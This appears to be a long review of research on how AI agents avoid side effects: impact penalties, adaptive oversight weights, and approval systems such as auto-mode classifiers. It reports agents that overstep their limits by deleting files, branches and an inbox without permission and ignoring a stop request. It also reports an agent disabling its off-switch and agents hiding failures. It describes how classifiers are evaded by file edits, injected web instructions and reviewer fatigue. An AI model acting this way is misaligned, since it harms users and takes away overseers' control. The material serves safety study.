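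The overall rate depends heavily on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The researchers counted a change as unauthorised if the agent made it before asking the user, which happened in 38.8% of these cases. On the clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. People also disagree about whether some changes are authorised. Three annotators reached a clear majority on 78 sampled changes and agreed with the program on 72 of them, but they split on others.

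*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write and run code. In one task, the user wants a script that appends the contents of one file to another without duplicating them if it runs twice. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the first file, which nobody asked it to change. On average, four leading agents completed 95% of the 150 tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm that the benchmark tests for.

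Those figures do not show how often coding agents do damage in ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues had models rewrite each task until a weaker agent caused harm, and kept only the tasks where this succeeded. Even for these tasks, the rate could be too low, because each test checks for one particular harm and an agent that caused a different one would pass. The tests look only at the final state of the files, so they miss a permission that the agent widened and then restored. The office benchmark would catch such a change because it checks each step.

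Both benchmarks solve the omelette problem by having a person or a model specify, for each task, what the agent may or must not break. This works for a fixed test, but it brings back the list that impact measures were supposed to replace, and a user who types a one-line request will not supply one. The older research is still useful for choosing a baseline. In an office, other people edit the same files, so comparing a folder with its starting state would attribute their edits to the agent. Inaction is also a safer baseline for files than for cars, since a pause by the agent rarely harms a folder. Reachability suggests a sensible way to rank changes. Sending an email would rank as more serious than emptying a file that has a backup, because the file can be restored and the email cannot be unsent.

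### Objections to impact measures

An impact measure records how large a change is, but not whether it is good. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases ten tonnes of oxygen and another releases two tonnes of poison, the poisonous process gets the smaller penalty. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as keeping the river drinkable, but a designer who could do this for everything that matters would hardly need an impact measure.

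Naiff and Goel (2023) reply in *Low-impact agency* that people agree more readily about whether a change is large than about whether it is good, and that overestimating impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. This is persuasive when the agent only misses a benefit, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide, but it does not help with the chemical plant, where the measure itself steers the agent to the worse of two options.

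Delayed effects are a more technical problem, which *Conservative Agency* illustrates with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent's one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the calculation assumes that the agent will then pursue the auxiliary goal and disable the switch one step later. The penalty for escaping shutdown is the difference between these values, so it is 1 when it should be 250. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the room failed the off-switch test for this reason.

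To capture delayed effects, researchers imagine the agent doing nothing for several steps after each option and compare the results. Turner and colleagues do this up to a fixed step, so they still miss later effects. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences at all later steps, which requires a good simulation of the world. Lindner and colleagues see another problem with assuming that the agent does nothing after each action. An agent considering a jump, for instance, cannot take into account that it would also land.

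Relative reachability and AUP measure what the agent itself can do, so they may not count the influence an agent gains by building an independent helper. Naiff and Goel, summarising work by Armstrong, explain that this avoids a penalty on gaining abilities but not one on losing them. For example, if the helper smashes every vase, the agent can no longer achieve the flower goal. But an agent with powerful enough helpers could change a great deal while keeping all its own options open. The designer could count the helper's actions as the agent's own, but this becomes difficult once the helper is outside the agent's control. A measure based on the state of the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of quantities, is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts changes regardless of who caused them.

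That kind of measure depends more on how the designer describes the world. Naiff and Goel recount an argument in which an AI calculates that its actions have nudged the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass by comparison. No neutral description avoids this problem, so the designer has to decide what matters. This may be easier than specifying human values in full, because rough stand-ins can work. For example, nobody values the Moon mainly for its own sake, but anything that made it disappear would also disturb much that people value.

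In AUP, choosing the auxiliary goals amounts to the same choice. If both goals in the worked example had been to reach the window, the penalty for walking through the vase would have been about 0.01, and the agent would have broken the vase. Random goals prevented this in the gridworlds, perhaps because a crate or a vase makes up much of such a small world. The SafeLife results are less reassuring. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned summary of the board with a random weighting of its squares, the penalty cut side effects by 48% on the task with random growth but made almost no difference when the agent had to remove red patterns. An office agent's world is far larger than the gridworlds or SafeLife, and a handful of random goals might not involve the customer database at all.

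### A penalty does not ask anyone

An impact penalty has the baseline and measure of a change trigger, but it has no threshold and no consequence beyond a lower score. The agent weighs the penalty against the reward for its task and carries on. If walking through the vase had earned 2 instead of 1, the AUP reward would have been 1.66, and the agent would have broken the vase without telling anyone. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on the penalty's strength, λ, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that AUP came with no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

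The same measurement could trigger a review instead. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would go around the vase without asking, which scores 0.015, but would have to stop for review before walking through it, which scores 0.51. Lindner and colleagues make a similar suggestion, treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. Review would answer much of the objection about value, because a person can see that the eggs are for the omelette or that the smaller pile of waste is poisonous. It would not catch effects that the measure misses, since nobody would be asked about them.

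Asking the user also has a drawback that a penalty avoids. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a policy of confirming with the user first cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the test does not simulate a full conversation with a user who replies.

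## Choosing how strict an impact penalty should be

What the agent in front of the vase does depends on λ, the weight on its impact penalty. With the rewards and penalties in that example, the agent breaks the vase when λ is below about 0.2, takes the detour when λ is between about 0.2 and 60, and stands still when λ is above 60.

Both numbers are meaningful only relative to the scale of the task reward. If the designer scored the same task out of 100 instead of 1, the range would run from about 20 to 6,000, and an agent with the default weight of 0.67 would break the vase. Turner and colleagues proved that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number must multiply λ by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour unchanged. They suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be, but such a belief is hard to turn into a number. Lindner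 and colleagues point out that a weight can also stand for a limit on impact, because some limit would produce the same behaviour. A limit would be easier to discuss, but the designer cannot tell which limit a weight stands for without working out what the agent will do.

### Starting strict and relaxing

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the obvious method, which is to start with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the designer might lower the weight a million times without effect, and the next reduction could move the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously.

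This can happen in the vase example if the detour disturbs much more than before, so that its scaled penalty is 0.45 instead of 0.015. The detour is then the best choice only when λ is between about 1.7 and 2. A designer who starts with λ at 10 and keeps halving it will see the agent do nothing at 10, 5 and 2.5, then break the vase at 1.25. The designer would have found the safe range by taking smaller steps, but has no way of knowing how small they need to be.

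If the detour's penalty were 0.48, no weight would work, because the agent would do nothing at weights above about 1.96 and break the vase at lower ones. Armstrong and Levinstein think a powerful AI might often be in this position, since the mere news that it had done something could affect economic policy or the development of AI. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, too, every weight leads to either a shutdown or a risk of releasing toxic waste.

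*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post that describes an early version of AUP, proposes a unit for the penalty's weight. The agent estimates the impact of making one paperclip, and the designer sets a budget of N times that impact. A plan's score is its task reward, which is at most 1, minus its impact divided by the budget. Any plan that exceeds the budget therefore scores below zero, which is lower than the score for doing nothing.

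A budget of paperclips is easier to picture than λ, but the designer still has to start with a small N and raise it. The post concedes that nobody knows which new plans N + 1 will allow until they try it. It also accepts a reader's objection that the scheme is open to abuse by greedy people, who may be tempted to raise N again after the agent is already useful.

### Letting outcomes set the weight

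*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) describes Calibrated Collective Oversight, a method that keeps adjusting the weight while the agent works.

Several evaluators score each action that the agent is considering. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a safety rule or anything else that produces a number. The options always include a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. If q₁, …, qₙ are the evaluators' scores, then

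penalty(a) = |q₁(a) − q₁(default)| + … + |qₙ(a) − qₙ(default)|

and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

task value(a) − λ × penalty(a)

with ties going to the default. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it uses the evaluators' scores instead of the agent's prospects for other goals. The evaluators do not have to agree on what is good. However, because the formula counts departures in both directions, an action also incurs a penalty when an evaluator considers it safer than the default.

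After each action, a person or program records a loss ℓ, from 0 for a harmless outcome to 1 for a bad one. The weight then changes as follows:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the target rate of bad outcomes and η is the step size. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a good one lowers it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Nine good outcomes cancel one bad one, so λ settles when one outcome in ten is bad.

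Suppose an agent can choose between a bold action, worth 1.0 with a penalty of 0.5, and a careful one, worth 0.6 with a penalty of 0.1. Only the bold action ends badly, and it does so every time. The agent prefers the bold action whenever λ is below 1. If λ is 0.97, it takes the bold action, and the bad outcome raises λ to 1.42. It then takes the careful action nine times, which brings λ back to 0.97, and takes the bold action again. This cycle can continue forever, with one bad outcome in every ten actions, because the rule adjusts only a single number and stores no information about which action is harmful.

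The update rule comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, developed for agents that must act on unreliable predictions. The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T actions and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η × T)

Above some level, λ_safe, the agent always chooses the default, which by assumption causes no loss, so λ starts to fall again. If λ does not start above λ_safe + η, it can never exceed that level, and therefore

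average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − starting λ) / η + 1) / T

If λ_safe is 5 and λ starts at 0, the extra term in the worked example is 11 / T. The average loss is then at most 21% after 100 actions, 11.1% after 1,000 and 10.1% after 10,000. These limits hold for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary chose.

The guarantee depends on the evaluators scoring harmful actions differently from the default. If no action is worth more than 1 above the default, a weight of 2 is enough to prevent harm when every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, but the weight may need to be 100 when the smallest such penalty is 0.01. If the evaluators give a well-hidden harm exactly the same scores as the default, no weight will prevent it.

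### Targets and results

Overman and Bayati ran two main experiments. In one, a coding agent proposed several solutions to each of 300 programming tasks, and some of the most thorough solutions contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Ten weaker models, which saw only part of the surrounding code, acted as evaluators. The default was the solution that had taken the least work. In the other experiment, an agent played two text-based games that offered unethical choices, and five weaker models acted as evaluators.

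The table shows the rate of bad outcomes in each experiment. The figures in brackets show the agent's performance (tasks solved or game reward) as a share of what it achieved without a penalty.

| Target | Coding | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 0% (41%) | 0% (65%) | 0% (57%) |
| 5% | 5.0% (49%) | 6.2% (73%) | 6.1% (73%) |
| 10% | 9.7% (53%) | 10.9% (91%) | 8.2% (76%) |
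| 15% | 14.0% (58%) | 12.7% (103%) | 12.0% (79%) |
| No penalty | 55.0% (100%) | 21.5% (100%) | 30.0% (100%) |

All the realised rates in the table are within three percentage points of their targets. Overman and Bayati think the rate in the first game exceeded the 5% target because 100 steps were too few for the extra term in the bound to disappear.

The method also handled changing conditions. In another coding test with a 5% target, the chance of a flawed option rose from 20% to 80% and later fell back. The rates of bad outcomes in the three phases were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. With a rival method, in which the evaluators voted on each solution and the pass mark adjusted automatically, the rate reached 18.2% in the middle phase. In a gridworld where the risk of harming animals varied with the seasons, agents with fixed and adaptive weights caused harm in about the same share of steps (22.5%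 and 22.9%), but the adaptive agent earned more reward (70 compared with 62).

The penalty greatly reduced performance in the coding experiment, where the agent solved 29.0% of the tasks with no penalty, 15.3% with a 10% target and 12.0% with the default alone. Using the agent's preferred solution on a random 18% of tasks and the default on the rest would have done almost as well as the 10% target, solving about 15.1%, with a hidden flaw in about 9.9%. The evaluators seem to have added little in this experiment, though similar arithmetic suggests that they helped more in the games.

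The random method would have required knowing in advance that 55% of the preferred solutions were flawed. The update rule found a suitable weight without this information, and it can do so even with few evaluators. When the coding test was repeated with another family of models and a 10% target, the actual rate was 12.2% with one evaluator and 9.7% with ten. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees nothing about how useful the agent's decisions will be. Their usefulness depends on how well the evaluators tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

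### A failure rate in place of a weight

With this method, a person chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of λ. The retailer can compare a target of 10% with its own staff's error rate, or with the cost of correcting errors, which it could not do with a weight of 0.67. The target also means the same thing whether the designer scores the task out of 1 or out of 100.

Units still matter, because the step size η and the starting weight are on the same scale as λ. If the designer multiplied the task values by 100 and left η alone, λ_safe in the worked example would rise from 5 to 500, and the extra term from 11 / T to 1,001 / T. The long-run target would be the same, but the agent could take about ninety times as long to get equally close to it. A poor step size can do damage in the meantime. In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossing a crowd hit somebody when the step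 size was 50, but not when it was 100, 500 or 1,000.

The designer also needs a safe default. In the coding test, Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing one, and the realised rates ranged from 9.8% to 11.1% against a target of 10%. Somebody must also define a bad outcome and have the authority to decide how many are acceptable. These are still value judgements, but people outside the project can understand and object to them.

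### What a long-run average allows

A guarantee about an average does not limit what happens at any one moment. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot was supposed to stay at least two metres from the nearest person on average, but even in the runs without a collision, it came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of somebody.

It also allows a run of failures at the start. If λ starts at 0, rises by 0.45 after each bad outcome and has to reach 9 before the agent stops choosing a harmful action, the agent can fail twenty times in a row. The designer can avoid this by starting with a high λ and accepting a long idle period while it falls by 0.05 at a time. But λ will keep falling until something goes wrong, so the designer discovers the danger much as they would by relaxing the penalty by hand. Unlike manual relaxation, the rule then tightens the penalty automatically, which is useful if the damage was small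 or repairable.

The rule can respond only to outcomes that somebody observes. Random recording errors tend to average out, and Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D actions adds at most D / T to the bound. Systematic errors are more serious. If whoever records outcomes misses half of the bad ones, the rule will hold the recorded rate near 10% while the true rate is near 20%. An agent that hid its failures well would lower its own penalty. In the coding experiment, the researchers knew which solutions were flawed because they had arranged for the flaws themselves. In the games, the model that played also labelled the violations, in separate queries. A company using the method would seldom have such complete records.

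The method therefore suits harms that are frequent, visible and easy to correct, such as emails from the recruiting tool that give the wrong interview time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. If a company accepted one disaster in a million actions and kept the step size at 0.5, each uneventful action would lower λ by 0.0000005, with no correction until the first disaster.

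Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the average is also the wrong quantity to control when harm is irreparable. If each of 1,000 actions has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the average risk is 0.1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that an agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The agent therefore can't learn these risks from experience.

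Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and advice about one situation also applies to similar ones, the agent can act alone in familiar situations and ask in unfamiliar ones. Over time it needs to ask about a shrinking share of its actions, while its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

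## Deciding which agent actions need approval

In Plaut and colleagues' theory, the agent itself recognises when a situation is unfamiliar enough that it should ask for help. Companies that sell agents rarely rely on that alone. They add an action review, in which a person or program checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out.

### One action through a review system

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a program's code, which may be on the developer's computer, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks the ones that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them.

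The example comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, explains how the company's programming assistant now handles such a command in "auto mode", where an AI model replaces the human approver.

Claude Code applies fixed rules first. The developer or an employer can write rules that always allow or always refuse certain commands, but Claude Code ignores allow rules so broad that they would cover almost any command, such as one permitting every Python program. It also allows anything that only reads or searches files, and any edit inside the project folder, because the developer can review those edits later through version control.

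No rule covers the deletion, so it goes to a classifier, a language model with more than twenty default grounds for blocking an action. These include causing irreversible loss, weakening security, sending data outside the company and skipping checks on shared systems. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a second stage examines the same material more carefully. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

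The classifier compares the agent's action with what the user authorised and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. It blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the developer may have meant only the local branches.

The developer may never hear about the refusal, because Claude Code sends it to the agent, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent might then delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the developer meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the developer. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption, which makes a strict threshold more tolerable.

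For a few actions, the user's permission is not enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A developer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Reversibility classes and numerical cut-offs

Anthropic's classifier weighs reversibility along with many other considerations. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler system that sorts actions by reversibility first. The system is part of an open-source agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The agent's developers assign every type of action to one of three classes.

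| Class | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The action goes ahead |

The middle class of actions is necessary because a click can do anything from opening a menu to ordering a pizza. The language model has to judge each click in context, so sorting actions into classes reduces the number of difficult judgements but does not eliminate them.

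Reversibility is also an incomplete guide to harm. Reading somebody's private messages can't be undone, even though it changes nothing on the computer. Adding an item to a shopping basket does change something, but hardly anyone would mind. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try the system, six thought approving additions to a basket was unnecessary. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred too many prompts to too few, and four wanted an option besides approving or refusing.

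A numerical system can take harm into account directly. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) describes a design from the technology company Cisco that gives each tool a risk score, out of 10 in the paper's examples. When an agent proposes a task, a language model lists the tools the task needs, takes the highest of their scores as the task's risk, and estimates its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. In the examples, a person must approve the task if its risk exceeds 8.0 or the uncertainty exceeds 0.6.

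| Task | Risk | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a compromised database and restore a backup | 9.5 | 0.75 | A security analyst decides |
| Count new sales leads and post the total in a chat channel | 3.0 | 0.10 | Approved automatically |

These numbers are illustrative, and Fleming and colleagues report no trial of the system. Because risk and uncertainty have separate cut-offs, a task with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 goes ahead, while one with a risk of 8.1 and an uncertainty of 0.01 waits for a person's approval. If uncertainty stood for the chance of harm and risk for the size of the loss, the expected loss would be 4.7 for the first task and 0.08 for the second, so the system would be sending the wrong one for review.

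Still, one reason to keep the cut-offs separate is that a language model can be confidently wrong, and Fleming and colleagues leave the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates to future work. The risk cut-off works regardless of the model's confidence, as long as the model has listed the right tools.

### What current agents stop to confirm

Commercial agents do not follow a common standard for which actions need approval, and even products from one company differ. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer.

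| Agent | What it stopped to confirm | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Every action that needed a permission | Nothing, since it accepted no approval in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing in its remote browser | Nothing |
| Codex | Actions that needed a permission, by default | Hand the whole session's approvals to an AI reviewer |
| Claude chatbot | Most actions marked "Needs approval" | Always allow, ask or block, for each permission |
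| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, such as reading or deleting files | Grant access, but not withdraw it from that session |

In chat mode, ChatGPT needed permission to read a user's Gmail, but in agent mode it opened Gmail in its own browser without asking. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to stop this behaviour was to block the tool.

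On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in late October it began extending the default to most Claude apps. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), more recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

Developers also tell models when to pause. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also lists controlling side effects as one way to limit the damage from mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

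This is a standard rather than a rule, and applying it means considering what the user intended as well as whether the action can be reversed. In another incident from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting a job may be what the user wants, but only if it is the right job, so the agent should have asked which one.

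An agent may not pause when instructed to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. A company that depends on confirmation therefore needs software outside the model to enforce that step.

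### How often people stop a dangerous command

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. This rate does not show that the users were careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Most of these rejections are probably about the approach rather than any danger, so the two percentages measure different kinds of judgement. Still, the difference suggests that users will read a proposal and object to it if they can understand it and it comes at a point where they have an opinion about it.

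Anthropic measured vigilance directly in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

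The comparison has several strengths. The person and the classifier judged the same commands, and with more than a thousand testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. The testers did not know the study was about dangerous commands, so it reflects ordinary use, when nobody expects one.

The study is weaker evidence about developers at work, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. They might have been more careful with their own files, or less careful without an evaluator. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about subtle mistakes. It does not compare false alarms, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic does not report placing the dangerous prompt at random, so differences between testers or tasks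 may explain part of it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better.

Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% changes the risk at which a human review becomes worthwhile. With the same illustrative loss of 10,000 and review cost of 1, the condition p × q × L > c gives these break-even risks.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped (q) | Break-even risk (p) |
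|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the earlier illustration | 90% | 0.011% |
| Auto mode classifier | 89% | 0.011% |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.059% |
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.074% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.2% |

At the testers' overall rate, the break-even risk rises from 0.011% to about 0.07%, or one dangerous action in 1,360. The classifier should do even better than the table shows, because a classifier check is far less of a burden than an interruption.

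Using both reviewers would have helped very little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so adding them would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. With the same loss and cost, sending everything the classifier allows to a person would be worthwhile only if at least about 1.8% of all proposed actions were dangerous.

### The classifier's errors

The 89% figure comes from one of several tests of the classifier, and not the most demanding one. Anthropic had tested the system in March 2026 on real commands from its own staff, 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

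| | False alarms on 10,000 real commands | Misses on 52 overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

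The second stage prevents about eight false alarms per hundred harmless actions, but it lets through about ten more of every hundred overreaching ones. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the first stage alone is better when more than about one action in 13,000 is dangerous. That calculation leaves out how users respond, and many might switch off a system that blocks one harmless command in twelve. In the August data, 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode with no permission checks.

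*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse figures from an independent test. The test used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. On these tasks, 81% of the agent's dangerous actions went ahead. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

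Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so they do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. Most everyday commands are easier, but a user who gives vague instructions about shared systems should expect a rate worse than 17%.

Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of those attacks secret until the end, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks. Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try hijacking agents with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol using Codex's automatic reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded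 against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

Data from ordinary use also gives the experiment some support. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is not strong evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

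### Why asking more often can catch less

A stricter threshold reduces misses only if the reviewer checks the hundredth request as carefully as the first, and Anthropic's testers evidently did not.

Turan simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent and a reviewer who is perfect up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. With each further request, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. After ℓ requests with capacity C, the chance is

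r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The guard scores the risk of each agent action and sends those that score above a threshold to a reviewer. In one example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45 requests and 20% after 65.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
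|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how a stricter threshold could do harm but not how often it does. Figures from Anthropic's study allow a rough check. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through it. If the developer reviews every action and stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% among the rest, the developer stops 8% of them overall. If a program instead picks out 40 actions that include 90% of the dangerous ones, and the developer reviews only those, the developer stops 17% of that 90%, or about 15% of all dangerous actions. The developer would stop almost twice as many dangerous actions with a fifth of the prompts, though most would still get through.

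An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent only 26% of routine actions stopped every attack that came after 50 harmless actions, but it began to fail after about 100.

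Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 of these reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, so users could approve a harmless-looking line that ran a script they had never read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that learns what to allow from past approvals would then learn from some of the user's least careful decisions.

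Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more careful. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's goals and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions an AI model flagged. A third started by writing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

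| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Necessary actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18.0 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| AI model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 96.9% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | High |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions. "Never" would have been a better rule for private data, which none of the day's tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it. Yan cannot say why this group approved more, partly because its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them.

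### Actions that should still go to a person

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, even though the overreaching actions in Yan's study were milder. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions, each described in plain language, and knew what the assistant was supposed to achieve that day. So 13.6% is evidently not a fixed limit on human vigilance, though the studies differ in too many ways to identify what caused the gap.

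Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people remain essential because the conversation lacks some of the necessary information. A request such as "fix this bug" does not reveal which risks the user would accept, and even a perfect model could not infer that from the text. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the AI reviewer. They also point out that 15 of the 21 commercial systems they examined in April 2026 asked users to approve actions as they arose, and that none relied on a model alone. That last argument is much weaker now that Anthropic has made automatic review the default.

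The argument about missing information is harder to dismiss, because it matches the classifier's main weakness. When Anthropic's classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user agreed to. The experiment with 1,053 testers could not show whether people are better at judging this, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A hired tester, like the classifier, would have to infer whether a developer wanted the shared branches deleted, which the developer would know immediately.

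However, sending every flagged action to a person would lose some of the benefit of the classifier's accuracy. In Yan's second group, the AI model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people then approved 46% of them. Refusing every flagged action would have blocked all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. Refusal is better when the agent can find another way to do the task, but the system has to ask when only the user knows the answer.

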